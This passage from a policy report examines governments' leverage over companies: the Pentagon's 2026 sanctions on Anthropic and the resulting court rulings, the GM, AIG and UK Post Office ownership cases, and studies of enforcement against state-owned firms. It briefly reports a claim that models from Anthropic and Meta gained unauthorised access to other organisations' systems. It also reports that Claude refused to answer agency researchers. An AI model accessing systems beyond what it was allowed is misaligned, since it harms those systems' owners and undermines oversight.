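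Talks broke down in February 2026. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the first announcements, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

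Anthropic brought two cases because the two statutes send challenges to different courts. Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in northern California, ruled for the company on August 27. She held that the government had retaliated against it for protected speech, denied it notice and a hearing, and acted arbitrarily under the Administrative Procedure Act. The record was central to her decision. The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) recounts that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which an official wrote after two of the three challenged actions. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic could access its models after delivery, which the government later dropped.

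Lin's ruling also partly answers the problem that the president is not an agency. Citing *Dalton v. Specter*, she rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his powers. But several agencies had cut off Anthropic only because he told them to, and she held that they had imposed sanctions without legal authority (The National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*). Courts may therefore be able to review a president's pressure on a company by reviewing the actions of the departments that carry it out. This would not help US Steel as long as Trump or his designee can refuse consent without any department acting.

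On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic, upholding the other designation by two votes to one. It asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable and read ambiguous parts of the statute in the government's favour because the case involved national security. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The majority did not think the government had to show hostile intent, but the dissenting judge did, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only once. Contractors that use Claude in federal work still face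 legal risk.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties supported the request in an October 20 brief, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its decision before doing the review the statute requires (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

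Neither court reviewed the terms the Pentagon asked for. Lin said the department was free to choose its AI supplier, so Anthropic would have had little to complain about if the Pentagon had bought from someone else. The case reached a judge because officials then punished the company. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon, so the courts had nothing to examine about that deal, and Not For Private Gain is still asking whether OpenAI's safety committee ever reviewed the contract.

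### Faster, tailored and agreed

Defenders of such deals say they are faster than rules, fit the company better and have the company's consent. But their speed varies. Nvidia and AMD reached terms over a weekend, while Delaware's review of OpenAI took more than a year. The weekend deal then took months to fix legally, which offset some of the time it had saved.

The claim that agreements can be fitted to a particular company is stronger. A general rule could hardly have required every AI developer to put a safety committee inside its nonprofit parent, since most have no such parent. The attorneys general used OpenAI's structure to get a commitment that no legislature had imposed on anyone. However, *Not For Private Gain* notes that models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and the OpenAI terms do not apply to those companies.

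General rules may lead developers to promise less when they can be punished for breaking a promise. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, requires them to publish a safety framework and penalises them for not following it. OpenAI wrote a new framework to comply with this law and with European rules, and the advocacy group found it narrower than the company's older voluntary one. For example, the older framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the new one largely covers models it releases. This evidence is one critic's reading of one company's documents. Negotiated terms can be more demanding, as OpenAI's were, because the company gets something in return.

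Consent is the weakest of the three defences. Nvidia agreed to pay, but its alternative was to sell nothing, so its agreement shows only that it preferred the deal to being refused a licence. Such a choice would be fair if the government had a sound reason to refuse and the condition dealt with that reason, as with the guardrails on Anthropic's models. The people a dangerous model might harm are not parties to the deal, and a company cannot consent for them. Public comment is one of the few ways they can object before the decision.

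Officials can also use the same leverage to loosen safeguards. In February 2026 the administration punished Anthropic for keeping limits on how the military could use its models, and in June it restricted the company's models until they had more guardrails. These limits were of different kinds, and the government may have had reasons for treating them differently. The former officials warned that developers will hesitate to set any safeguard if the Pentagon can respond to one it dislikes with a supply chain designation. If an agency had made both demands by rule, it would have had to explain in public which safeguards it wanted and why, and the rules would have applied to Anthropic's competitors too.

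## What happened when governments ran or supervised companies as owners?

The governments that owned General Motors, AIG and the UK Post Office all said they would keep their distance from the companies. Outsiders took between one and about twenty years to find out how the governments had acted in practice. The US Treasury called itself a reluctant shareholder of GM while its officials decided which of the old company's debts the new one would honour. Independent trustees held the government's majority stake in AIG, but the Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept separate powers as the insurer's lender. British ministers treated the Post Office's accounting software as a matter for the company, which was using it to prosecute innocent people.

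### General Motors: a promise to stay out

The Treasury first lent GM $13.4 billion in December 2008, under President Bush, from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the bailout fund that Congress had approved that autumn. President Obama created a task force of cabinet members in February 2009, but a Treasury staff of 15 called the Auto Team did the daily work. Its leaders were Steven Rattner, who had co-founded a private equity firm, and Ron Bloom, a former investment banker who had headed collective bargaining for the steelworkers' union. In late March the team rejected GM's restructuring plan, and the government had GM replace its chief executive, Rick Wagoner.

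GM filed for bankruptcy on June 1. The day before, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Fact Sheet* (2009) set out the terms of the rescue. The Treasury would provide another $30.1 billion, receive about 60 per cent of a new GM and appoint most of its first directors. The fact sheet also listed four principles for the government as owner:

- It would sell its shares as soon as practicable.
- It reserved the right to set conditions before giving a company substantial help.
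- Once those conditions were in place, it would manage its stake in a "hands-off, commercial manner", stay out of daily operations and put no government employees on the board.
- It would vote only on core matters, such as choosing directors and approving major transactions.

The Los Angeles Times' *Obama vows to take passive role* quotes Obama as saying the government was acting as "reluctant shareholders". The second principle gave officials much more freedom than that phrase suggests, because the promise of restraint began only after they had set their conditions and reshaped the company.

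In March 2009, the Treasury's Auto Team told GM that it was closing dealerships too slowly. GM and Chrysler, which the Treasury was also rescuing, then sped up, and together they planned to drop more than 2,000 dealerships. Two senior members of Congress asked the Special Inspector General for TARP (SIGTARP), which Congress had created in the same law as the bailout, to investigate. In July 2010, SIGTARP's *Factors Affecting the Decisions of General Motors and Chrysler to Reduce Their Dealership Networks* concluded that the Treasury should have checked whether such rapid closures were necessary and considered the jobs that would be lost. Congress had already given the dealers a right to arbitration in December 2009, and GM offered to take back 661 of them the following March. The dealers got relief quickly compared with the other cases, partly because nearly every congressional district has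 car dealers.

### The Delphi pensions

The Treasury's role in a dispute over pensions took much longer to establish. GM had spun off its parts division, Delphi, in 1999. At the time the pension plan for salaried staff had enough money and the plan for hourly workers didn't, so GM promised three unions that it would make up the difference if Delphi failed to pay their members in full. Delphi went bankrupt in 2005. In July 2009 the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, the federal pension insurer, took over Delphi's pension plans, which were about $7 billion short, and paid many retirees less than Delphi had promised. GM topped up the pensions of 28,501 people, about 41 per cent of the roughly 70,000 in the plans. More than 20,000 salaried staff and 18,675 other hourly workers got nothing extra.

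Salaried retirees suspected that the administration had favoured a union that supported it. The Treasury said it had only advised GM. In its audit of August 15, 2013, SIGTARP rejected that description, at least for the largest union, the United Auto Workers (UAW), because the Treasury was buying the new GM and only a buyer could decide which obligations to take on. "Who would they be advising?" asked Christy Romero, the special inspector general, at the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform hearing *Oversight of the SIGTARP Report on Treasury's Role in the Delphi Pension* (2013).

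According to Romero, nobody negotiated the top-up. The union put it on a list of priorities, and Rattner and Bloom took this as a sign that the union expected to get it. The Treasury had made its money conditional on GM leaving bankruptcy within 40 days, although GM thought it needed 60 to 90, and Romero argued that the deadline gave the union more leverage. The audit found that other Delphi workers had no leverage because they were not active GM employees and could not hold up the bankruptcy (the Washington Examiner's *Obama's car czar pressured GM to accept union pension demand*).

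Former members of the Auto Team disputed parts of this. Harry Wilson told the hearing that the UAW's power came from representing nearly all of GM's hourly workforce, so the deadline added nothing to it. Matthew Feldman, the team's legal adviser, said every week in bankruptcy would have cost taxpayers $1 billion. GM owed the salaried staff nothing, having fully funded their plan in 1999. A GM official told the auditors that a top-up would have meant paying for their pensions twice. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, had concluded in 2011 that the Treasury seemed to defer to GM's business judgement on the pensions (GAO).

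SIGTARP's account of who made the decision deserves more weight than GAO's, because SIGTARP read internal emails and questioned the people involved, while GAO relied on court filings and other public documents and never interviewed the Auto Team about it. The Auto Team has the better case on whether the decision was reasonable, since a strike could have destroyed a company the Treasury had just spent billions to save. But nobody can test Wilson's claim about the deadline, because neither GM nor the Treasury ever tried to bargain over the top-up.

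Romero herself mostly objected to the Treasury's lack of candour. She said it could have announced that it had accepted the union's demand in order to avoid a long bankruptcy, and let taxpayers agree or disagree. An agency that made such a choice by issuing a regulation would have had to answer the salaried retirees' objections in writing. The salaried staff, unlike the union, took no part in the negotiations.

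### Officials who would not be interviewed

The audit took so long partly because three of the most important witnesses refused to talk. Romero told Congress in July 2012 that her staff had interviewed 43 people but not Bloom, Feldman or Wilson, who had all left the government (*Written Testimony of the Honorable Christy Romero*, 2012). SIGTARP could arrest people in criminal investigations, but it could not make a witness testify for an audit. Written records were no substitute, because officials had made many decisions during the crisis in meetings or by phone and often did not document them fully.

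Wilson told SIGTARP that he was too busy and would be no help, and Bloom gave no reason. Feldman said he had already given a long deposition in Delphi's bankruptcy in 2009, when he remembered the details better, and had hoped the transcript would be enough. His point about memory is fair, but the lawyers who questioned him in 2009 represented parties to the bankruptcy, not the public.

A congressional hearing changed their minds. The committee's Republican majority called all three to testify on July 10, 2012. The day before the hearing, the House Oversight Committee Democrats (2012) wrote that the men now appeared willing to be interviewed. The Delphi Salaried Retirees Association's *Winners and Losers in the Auto Bailout* (2012) attributed the change to a year of pressure and the threat of a subpoena, a legal order to testify. The association was hardly neutral, but the timing supports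 its explanation. The audit came out 13 months later, four years after the decision.

The committee also had trouble getting documents from the Treasury. Michael Turner, a Republican who represented many of the retirees in Ohio, told the 2013 hearing that members had needed a subpoena. That hearing was the committee's fifth on the subject, and the parties drew opposite conclusions from the same audit. Democrats said it cleared the administration because a GM official had decided not to help the salaried staff, while Turner said it proved that the Treasury had been in charge. The audit made no recommendations, according to the Dayton Daily News' *Feds didn't restore Delphi pensions because retirees had 'no leverage'*, and the officials it described had long since left. In Bovens's terms, the auditors got an explanation, but it had few consequences for anyone.

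It was also hard to judge the Treasury as an investor. In late 2010 it sold a large block of GM shares at $33 each, when it needed $44.59 to stay on course to recover its money. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2011), another body created by the bailout law, said that wanting a quick exit might justify selling at a loss. But the Treasury had stated conflicting goals at different times, so almost any decision would serve one of them. It sold its last shares in December 2013 and ended up $10.5 billion short, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors*.

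### AIG: votes in a trust

The New York Fed, by contrast, created the AIG Credit Facility Trust in January 2009 to hold its 79.9 per cent stake in AIG for the Treasury's benefit, because it did not want ownership to conflict with its work as a bank supervisor. It chose three trustees: Jill Considine, who had run the main American clearing house for securities; Chester Feldberg, a former New York Fed official and banker; and Douglas Foshee, who headed a gas pipeline company.

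The trustees could vote the shares at their discretion, which let them choose AIG's directors, but they had to act in the interest of the Treasury, which owned the proceeds from the shares. The trust agreement recorded the New York Fed's view that repaying the government and avoiding disruption to financial markets were both consistent with getting the most for the shares. In mid-2009 the trustees backed six new directors, who joined the board that summer. The trustees did not manage the business, as they told a House committee in May 2009.

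But votes were only part of the government's power over AIG. The New York Fed was still its main lender, with a say in major decisions and observers at board meetings. The Treasury had separately invested $40 billion in November 2008. Henry Paulson, then Treasury secretary, had picked the chief executive, Edward Liddy, before the trust existed. Neither of the big public controversies about AIG involved decisions by the trustees.

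One controversy was over the roughly $168 million in bonuses that AIG paid in March 2009 to staff of the unit whose trades had nearly bankrupted it. A SIGTARP audit that October found that New York Fed officials had known about these payments for months before the Treasury learned of their size, so the Treasury had invested $40 billion without information the New York Fed already had. The other controversy was over AIG's trading partners, mostly large banks, which in effect got the full value of their contracts, about $62 billion. SIGTARP reported in November 2009 that the New York Fed had made only limited efforts to negotiate a discount and had chosen not to use its influence as a regulator.

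In January 2010 Darrell Issa, a Republican congressman, released emails in which the New York Fed's lawyers had asked AIG to remove from a 2008 securities filing a statement that the banks had been paid in full. The New York Fed replied that commenting on the filing was ordinary legal work and that AIG was responsible for what it disclosed. Even so, the New York Fed, a lender with great power over AIG, had influenced what the company's other investors could read. In June 2010 the Congressional Oversight Panel criticised the government for not pressing private lenders harder to share the cost of the rescue, and for letting the same small group of lawyers and bankers act in several roles.

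The panel still favoured trusts, having recommended in 2009 that the Treasury consider putting its GM and Chrysler shares into one to protect them from political pressure. The AIG trust probably did keep political pressure out of how its shares were voted. But it also added another group of people who, when the public asked about a decision at AIG, could truthfully say that someone else had made it. The trust ended in January 2011, when a restructuring passed its shares to the Treasury and left the Treasury with 92 per cent of AIG, so the government gave up the independent trustees just as its stake became largest. By December 2012 the Treasury had sold all its shares, and the overall gain on the rescue was $22.7 billion.

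### The Post Office: a company at arm's length

The UK Post Office has always belonged to the state, through Royal Mail until 2012 and directly since then. Self-employed sub-postmasters run most of its branches. From 1999 the Post Office gave them Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, which sometimes showed money missing when none was. The Post Office made sub-postmasters repay these false shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, and some went to prison, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*. The Post Office brought most of the cases itself, which it could do because English law lets any person or company start a prosecution.

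A government unit called the Shareholder Executive, which became part of UK Government Investments (UKGI) in 2016, managed the state's stake in the Post Office. From 2012, one of its officials sat on the company's board as the shareholder's director. Ministers chose the chairman and funded the company but treated its operations as the company's responsibility.

In May 2010 Ed Davey, the minister for postal affairs, refused to meet Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster who led the campaign against Horizon. Davey wrote that the government kept an arm's-length relationship with the Post Office and that Horizon was an operational matter. Bates replied that the government owned all the shares and, by being hands-off, had left the institution to "thugs in suits". Davey met him that October but then relied on the Post Office's assurances. He told the public inquiry in 2024 that the Post Office had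 lied to him.

Five years later another minister, Lucy Neville-Rolfe, asked more of the company by telling its new chairman, Tim Parker, to look into the complaints. Parker commissioned a review from a senior barrister, Jonathan Swift, who in February 2016 recommended further work on Horizon and on past prosecutions. Parker took legal advice and did not circulate the report to the rest of the board, which included the government's own director. He sent the minister only a letter summarising it. He later told the inquiry that keeping the report from the board had been a mistake.

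The shareholder's director could also step aside from the most important decisions. In March 2019, the judge Peter Fraser ruled for 555 sub-postmasters who were suing the Post Office over their contracts. The board decided to ask him to withdraw for bias, a request the courts rejected. Tom Cooper, the UKGI official on the board, took no part in that decision because he thought a government representative should not be involved in an attack on a judge. His reason was respectable, but a wholly state-owned company still attacked the judge with the state's money, and no one in government had to defend the choice.

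In his second main ruling, in December 2019, Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. He compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat. The Court of Appeal began quashing convictions in large numbers in April 2021.

The inquiry, led by retired judge Wyn Williams, started in 2020 without power to compel witnesses, and the main campaign group refused to take part. In June 2021 the government converted it to a statutory inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005, which let Williams demand documents and evidence on oath. Ministers, UKGI officials and Post Office executives then had to answer questions in public. The first volume of his final report, published in July 2025, covered the harm and the compensation. Williams found that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives because of the scandal. He left who was responsible to later volumes, so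 what Davey, Parker and Cooper told him is testimony, not a finding.

The government, as owner, has had to pay for most of the damage. By September 30, 2026, about £1,731 million had gone to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Hyde (2026) argues in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* that the process has been slow and adversarial, and blames the Post Office more than its lawyers. Lloyd writes that the fight for justice sped up dramatically after ITV broadcast a television drama in January 2024. That same month the business secretary, Kemi Badenoch, dismissed the Post Office's chairman, Henry Staunton. Since the government had the power to dismiss the chairman, it could also have insisted on an independent investigation of Horizon in 2010.

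### Which checks worked, and how late

The table gives the main disclosure in each case and the time it took to emerge.

| What came out | Who brought it out | Delay | Source of their power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Treasury never tested whether GM and Chrysler needed to close dealerships so fast | SIGTARP, July 2010 | About 16 months | The 2008 bailout law |
| The Treasury decided on the UAW's Delphi top-up | SIGTARP, August 2013, with pressure from a House committee | Four years | The same law, and the committee's subpoena power |
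| The New York Fed made little effort to get a discount from AIG's trading partners | SIGTARP, November 2009 | One year | The same law |
| Horizon could create false shortfalls | Sub-postmasters in court, December 2019 | About 20 years | Contract law |
| How ministers and the shareholder's director dealt with the complaints | The Post Office inquiry, at hearings in 2024 | Up to 14 years | The Inquiries Act 2005 |

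SIGTARP was fastest because it already existed, had a budget and staff, and knew which spending to trace. It was slow only when it needed people who did not want to talk. The Post Office inquiry could compel witnesses, but only after ministers, whose own department was under scrutiny, had agreed to set it up. A permanent watchdog with the power to compel former officials to testify would have both advantages, but neither country had one.

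Legislators were most useful when a local interest or party rivalry gave them a reason to persist. The Delphi retirees were among Turner's voters. In Britain James Arbuthnot, a Conservative MP, took up the sub-postmasters' cause after one of them turned out to be his constituent. Parliament is still raising questions, and in October 2026 the government accepted a select committee's recommendation to investigate the software that branches used before Horizon. Legislators could also exaggerate. Republicans presented the Delphi decision as political favouritism, which SIGTARP's evidence does not establish.

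In the Post Office case, the victims held the company to account, which a public body should have done. They found outside investors to fund their lawsuit and settled it for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal costs and the funders' share. They could sue because they had contracts with the company.

These three cases are among the best documented because somebody investigated them, so we can't infer from them how often state owners interfere quietly or how often they behave well. Private companies have also brought false prosecutions, and regulators have missed dangerous products. Without a comparison, the cases don't show that the same failures would have been rarer or come to light sooner under ordinary regulation. GM and AIG were emergency rescues in which the government took majority stakes, while the Post Office was an old public service that had always prosecuted people. A 10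 per cent stake bought outside a crisis could go wrong in ways not seen in any of these cases.

The American watchdogs have since closed, the Congressional Oversight Panel in 2011 and SIGTARP in 2024, and both had authority only over the bailout. No comparable body monitors the government's stakes in Intel and MP Materials. Inspectors general at the Commerce and Defense departments can audit how officials handle the shares, but the president can remove these inspectors, and Trump dismissed the one at Defense in January 2025. Trump holds the US Steel veto himself, and no inspector general covers the White House.

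## Do governments enforce the rules against companies they own?

Governments seem to punish public facilities a little less than private ones, but almost all the evidence concerns bodies such as city water utilities rather than companies in which a government holds some of the shares. In the main American study, regulators were about 20 per cent less likely to fine public power plants and hospitals than private ones that had also broken clean-air rules. Later studies have produced conflicting results on whether public owners break rules more often. The US president has gained more control over the agencies that regulate companies in which the federal government holds shares, but so far nobody appears to have shown that one of those companies escaped a penalty because of the government's stake.

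### What a penalty costs the owner

When a government buys shares in a company, its regulators keep all their powers over that company but may become less willing to use them.

Officials may go easy on a company to protect the value of the state's shares, but they have less reason to do so with fines, because the government collects the money. If a federal agency fined Intel $1 billion, the government would lose roughly $100 million as a 10 per cent shareholder and collect the whole fine. Even if it owned the whole company, it would break even. An order to stop selling a product, however, brings in no money. If such an order cut Intel's share price by a tenth, the government's stake, recently worth about $41 billion, would lose about $4 billion on paper.

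The political consequences probably matter more. Officials who have presented a stake as a success would have to explain why their own company broke the law. State-owned bodies also tend to have allies in the legislature. In the 1970s the Tennessee Valley Authority kept building the Tellico Dam even though the dam threatened an endangered fish. The Supreme Court stopped the project in 1978, and a year later Congress exempted the dam from the law. Around that time the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded that large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation might be incompatible.

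### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

Wilson and Rachal relied on case studies. Four decades later, *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared thousands of public and private facilities that do much the same work under the same federal rules.

They expected public facilities to break the rules more often. A private firm can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while the manager of a city utility needs politicians to approve higher charges. They also expected regulators to be more lenient with public facilities. A fine on a city utility falls on the public the regulator serves, and nobody can credibly threaten to close a town's only water supplier. Public bodies are also more likely to get a penalty overturned through the courts or the legislature.

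The data came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Clean Air Act records covered 3,102 power plants, 346 of them government-owned, and 1,009 hospitals, 186 of them government-owned, from 2000 to 2011. The Safe Drinking Water Act records covered 4,277 utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, 3,797 of them government-owned, from 2010 to 2013. The statistical models controlled for differences such as facility size, past violations, state, and local poverty and unemployment. The comparison of penalties included only facilities that had broken the rules.

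| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals: out of compliance | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Power plants and hospitals: high-priority violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Power plants and hospitals: any sanction after a violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Power plants and hospitals: a fine after a violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
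| Water utilities: health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water utilities: monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Water utilities: formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely | No |

These percentages make some small differences look large. In a typical year about 11 per cent of the power plants and hospitals were out of compliance, so a 9 per cent gap is about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the clean-air comparison to all kinds of facilities, the public ones still did worse, but the gap was no longer statistically significant.

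The main evidence of leniency is the fines. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the gap in enforcement between public and private water utilities is also evidence, because their records cover nearly every large utility. But even with complete records, chance can affect which utilities are penalized, and a gap that large would appear fairly often even if regulators treated both groups alike.

The design also leaves other explanations open. Governments don't choose at random which plants to own, and they may end up with older or poorer ones in ways that county statistics miss. A regulator that fines a city less may be making it spend the money on repairs, which could do more for the air. For water utilities, the EPA gives states no definitions of ownership types and doesn't verify what they report, according to GAO's *Private Water Utilities*. The records also contain only the violations that regulators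 found, so if inspectors look less closely at public facilities, the true gap is wider.

The study's main limitation as evidence about state shareholding is that the regulator usually had no financial interest in the plant. Local governments owned most of the public facilities, while the EPA and state agencies enforced the rules. The study therefore measures how governments treat each other more than how an owner treats its own investment. The closest thing to a part-owned company in the data is a group of 61 public-private partnerships among the water utilities, which the study counts as public. Intel also differs from public utilities because it sells its products for profit and doesn't need a city council's permission to raise prices, so there is little reason to expect it to break more rules because the government owns a tenth of it.

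Konisky warned that privatisation can bring a loss of accountability and overspending on infrastructure, and he did not treat the results as a case for selling public utilities (Indiana University, *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, 2015). Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, suggest subsidies to help public bodies comply and different incentives for regulators, among other measures.

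### Later studies, including China

Later studies of American drinking water disagree. Fu, Liu and Swallow (2020), in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, also found more health violations at publicly owned systems, but they found fewer failures to monitor and report, the category in which Konisky and Teodoro had found public systems furthest behind. *Can Private Water Companies Deliver Quality?* covers 52,011 systems over the same years as the 2016 article, including the small ones it left out, and finds that private systems did worse on both procedure and water quality. Sorensen Montoya compared municipal systems that private companies bought with similar systems that stayed public, following both over time. The sales led to 1.4 fewer violations and cut an index of regulated contaminants by 20 per cent. This design separates the effect of ownership from other differences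 between systems better than a comparison at one point in time, though towns that sell may still differ from towns that don't.

All three studies measure violations. None directly tests whether regulators punish public owners less, so there is little evidence to confirm or contradict the 2016 article on that question.

China has state-owned companies that run as businesses, which makes them more like Intel than a water department is. Eaton and Kostka (2017) documented many environmental violations by the very large firms that the central government manages. One of these firms was the oil company Sinopec, whose leaking pipeline in Qingdao caught fire and killed 62 people. The study gives no violation rate for comparable private firms, so it can't show that state ownership led to more violations.

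Two statistical studies of Chinese pollution rules disagree about whether state-owned firms respond more than private ones. Maurel and Pernet, in *New Evidence on the Soft Budget Constraint*, found that cities under special controls cut their sulphur dioxide emissions after 2006, but that private firms drove the improvement, and industries dominated by state firms responded less. The economist János Kornai coined the term "soft budget constraint" to describe the position of a firm that expects the state to cover its losses and so has less to fear from a penalty. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *State ownership and cost‐effectiveness of environmental policies*, found instead that state-owned firms cut emissions more than private ones in response to government mandates. The state firms mostly invested in cleaner equipment, while the private firms mostly produced less.

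The two results may be compatible, because a government can use its ownership either to make companies pay for cleaner air or to shield them from the rule so that their output stays cheap. If so, enforcement after a government buys a stake depends largely on what the people in charge want from the company.

### When the regulator answers to the shareholder

Strada worries about this concentration of control. His example is ChemCo, an imaginary maker of cleaning products whose largest shareholder is the federal government. A whistleblower tells the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that ChemCo has hidden evidence that its main product causes cancer. The president, who is up for re-election and has boasted about the investment, tells the SEC's chairman to drop the case or lose his job, and the chairman drops it.

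Presidents could always make that call, but in Strada's account the chairman can no longer safely refuse. Congress set up agencies such as the SEC so that the president could dismiss their leaders only for good cause, and the Supreme Court allowed this in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). When Strada wrote in late 2025, that ruling still officially stood, but he expected the Court to overturn it soon. He lists four such agencies with authority over Intel. The SEC polices its financial statements, the Federal Trade Commission its mergers, the Federal Communications Commission some of its wireless products, and the National Labor Relations Board its treatment of unions.

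A president with this control could also protect a company in which the government owns nothing, because a friend or donor runs it. A government stake adds a motive to use that power, and the president may have a private motive as well. Accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, according to ethics filings that Fortune reported and Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size* summarised. The White House said his children manage his assets in a trust, and according to the summary, nobody had alleged insider trading.

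Strada's cases are hypothetical, but something similar may be happening in nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and regulated the industry. Congress split up the commission because one body could not do both jobs without a conflict of interest, former Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chair Allison Macfarlane explains in Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *How the Trump Administration Is Reshaping Nuclear Oversight*. The NRC took over safety in 1975. The government may now have a financial interest in the industry. Under a reported deal to build about $80 billion of Westinghouse reactors, it would arrange the financing and speed up permits, and could receive 20 per cent of future profits, according to Particle.news' *White House Nuclear Push Draws Safety Warnings*. It could also get a 20 per cent stake in the company.

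Three current officials told E&E News that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department (*How the NRC lost its independence*). ProPublica obtained records of a meeting at which an official who later became the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy said, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do." The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Congress that the commission was not under attack (Portuondo (2026), *‘Not under attack’: NRC chair dismisses claims of Trump interference*). The White House said the Westinghouse deal left the safety rules unchanged.

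The officials' accounts support Strada's claim that a president can now direct a safety regulator, but they don't show that ownership was the reason for doing so. In June 2025, months before the Westinghouse deal, Trump fired an NRC commissioner who had defended the agency's independence, and the administration wanted more reactors quickly in any case.

### Who else can enforce the rules

State-owned companies sometimes pay heavy fines. In November 2014 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined five banks on the same day for failures in their foreign exchange trading. RBS, which was mostly state-owned, paid £217 million, and HSBC, which had no state owner, paid £216 million. In 2022 the French competition authority fined the electricity company EDF €300 million when the state owned more than 80 per cent of it. Both regulators were legally independent of ministers. These cases count against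 the idea that state ownership always leads to leniency, but they don't answer Strada.

Volkswagen is a better test of enforcement when the government's stake is smaller. The German state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of the votes, and in 2018 prosecutors in that state fined the company €1 billion for cheating on diesel emissions tests. The money went into the state's budget. But American regulators had exposed the cheating in 2015, which German regulators had missed, and after that a German prosecutor would have found it very hard to do nothing.

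American states are probably the most useful check on a federal shareholder, because their officials don't work for the president. If the federal government owned a tenth of OpenAI, California's suit against the company would still not need Washington's approval. States have less power over bodies that the federal government owns outright. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Kentucky could not make federal facilities, including Tennessee Valley Authority plants, obtain state air permits, because Congress had not clearly agreed to that requirement. Congress changed the law the following year, but it could also reduce states' powers by overriding their laws with federal ones.

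Where a statute allows them, private suits can partly make up for weak government enforcement. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue polluters directly, and in 2024 US Steel agreed to pay a $5 million penalty to settle such a suit over its Clairton plant near Pittsburgh. Under California's AI safety law, SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties.

Career staff are a less certain protection. Inspectors and lawyers open most cases, and a political appointee who shuts one down has to overrule people who may keep records or talk to Congress. This protection lasts only while those people stay in their jobs. According to ProPublica, 443 people left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and 57 joined between January 2025 and February 2026.

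### Has the federal portfolio received leniency?

A company breaking a rule and escaping punishment is not enough to show favouritism, since regulators let many violations go. Better evidence would be any of the following:

- an exemption that covers the company but not its competitors;
- a case that an agency drops or reduces after the government invests, while similar cases against other firms continue;
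- a fall in the company's inspections or fines after the investment, compared with those of similar firms;
- internal records in which officials mention the stake as a reason to hold back.

US Steel looks at first like an example of a government relaxing rules for a company it partly controls. On November 21, 2025, one day after Trump used the golden share to appoint a director, he gave coke plants two more years under older, looser limits on toxic emissions (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Grants Regulatory Relief from Burdensome EPA Restrictions*, 2025). Coke is baked coal that steelmakers burn in blast furnaces, and US Steel makes it at Clairton, where an explosion had killed two workers that August. The company told The Allegheny Front that it had asked for the exemption. Trump's appointees at the EPA had earlier decided that the industry didn't need one, according to *Trump admin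 flip-flops again on coke industry break* (Reilly, 2025).

The exemption is good evidence that the administration was lenient, but poor evidence that ownership caused the leniency. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Steel Mill Emissions Exemption Targeted in New Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the exemption covered every coke plant in the country, so US Steel's competitors got the same relief. The EPA (2025) acknowledged US Steel's request by email on April 1, more than two months before the golden share gave the government a veto. By early May the administration had approved dozens of requests from other companies (Troy (2025), in *U.S. Steel seeks presidential pass to disregard Biden-era emissions standards*). The government also earns nothing from the golden share, so it had no investment to protect. Environmental groups sued over the exemption in December 2025. They had to challenge the exemption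 itself, because a plant that meets the looser limits is not breaking the law.

The evidence of special treatment is somewhat stronger for Intel. Trump had called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign, but dropped the demand after the company agreed to hand over shares. He told reporters that Tan had come in "wanting to keep his job", according to The Cable's *Court challenge threatens Trump's industrial agenda*. The Commerce Department also gave up most of the conditions on Intel's grant when the department became a shareholder. But these were concessions in a bargain, and neither involved a regulator ignoring a violation.

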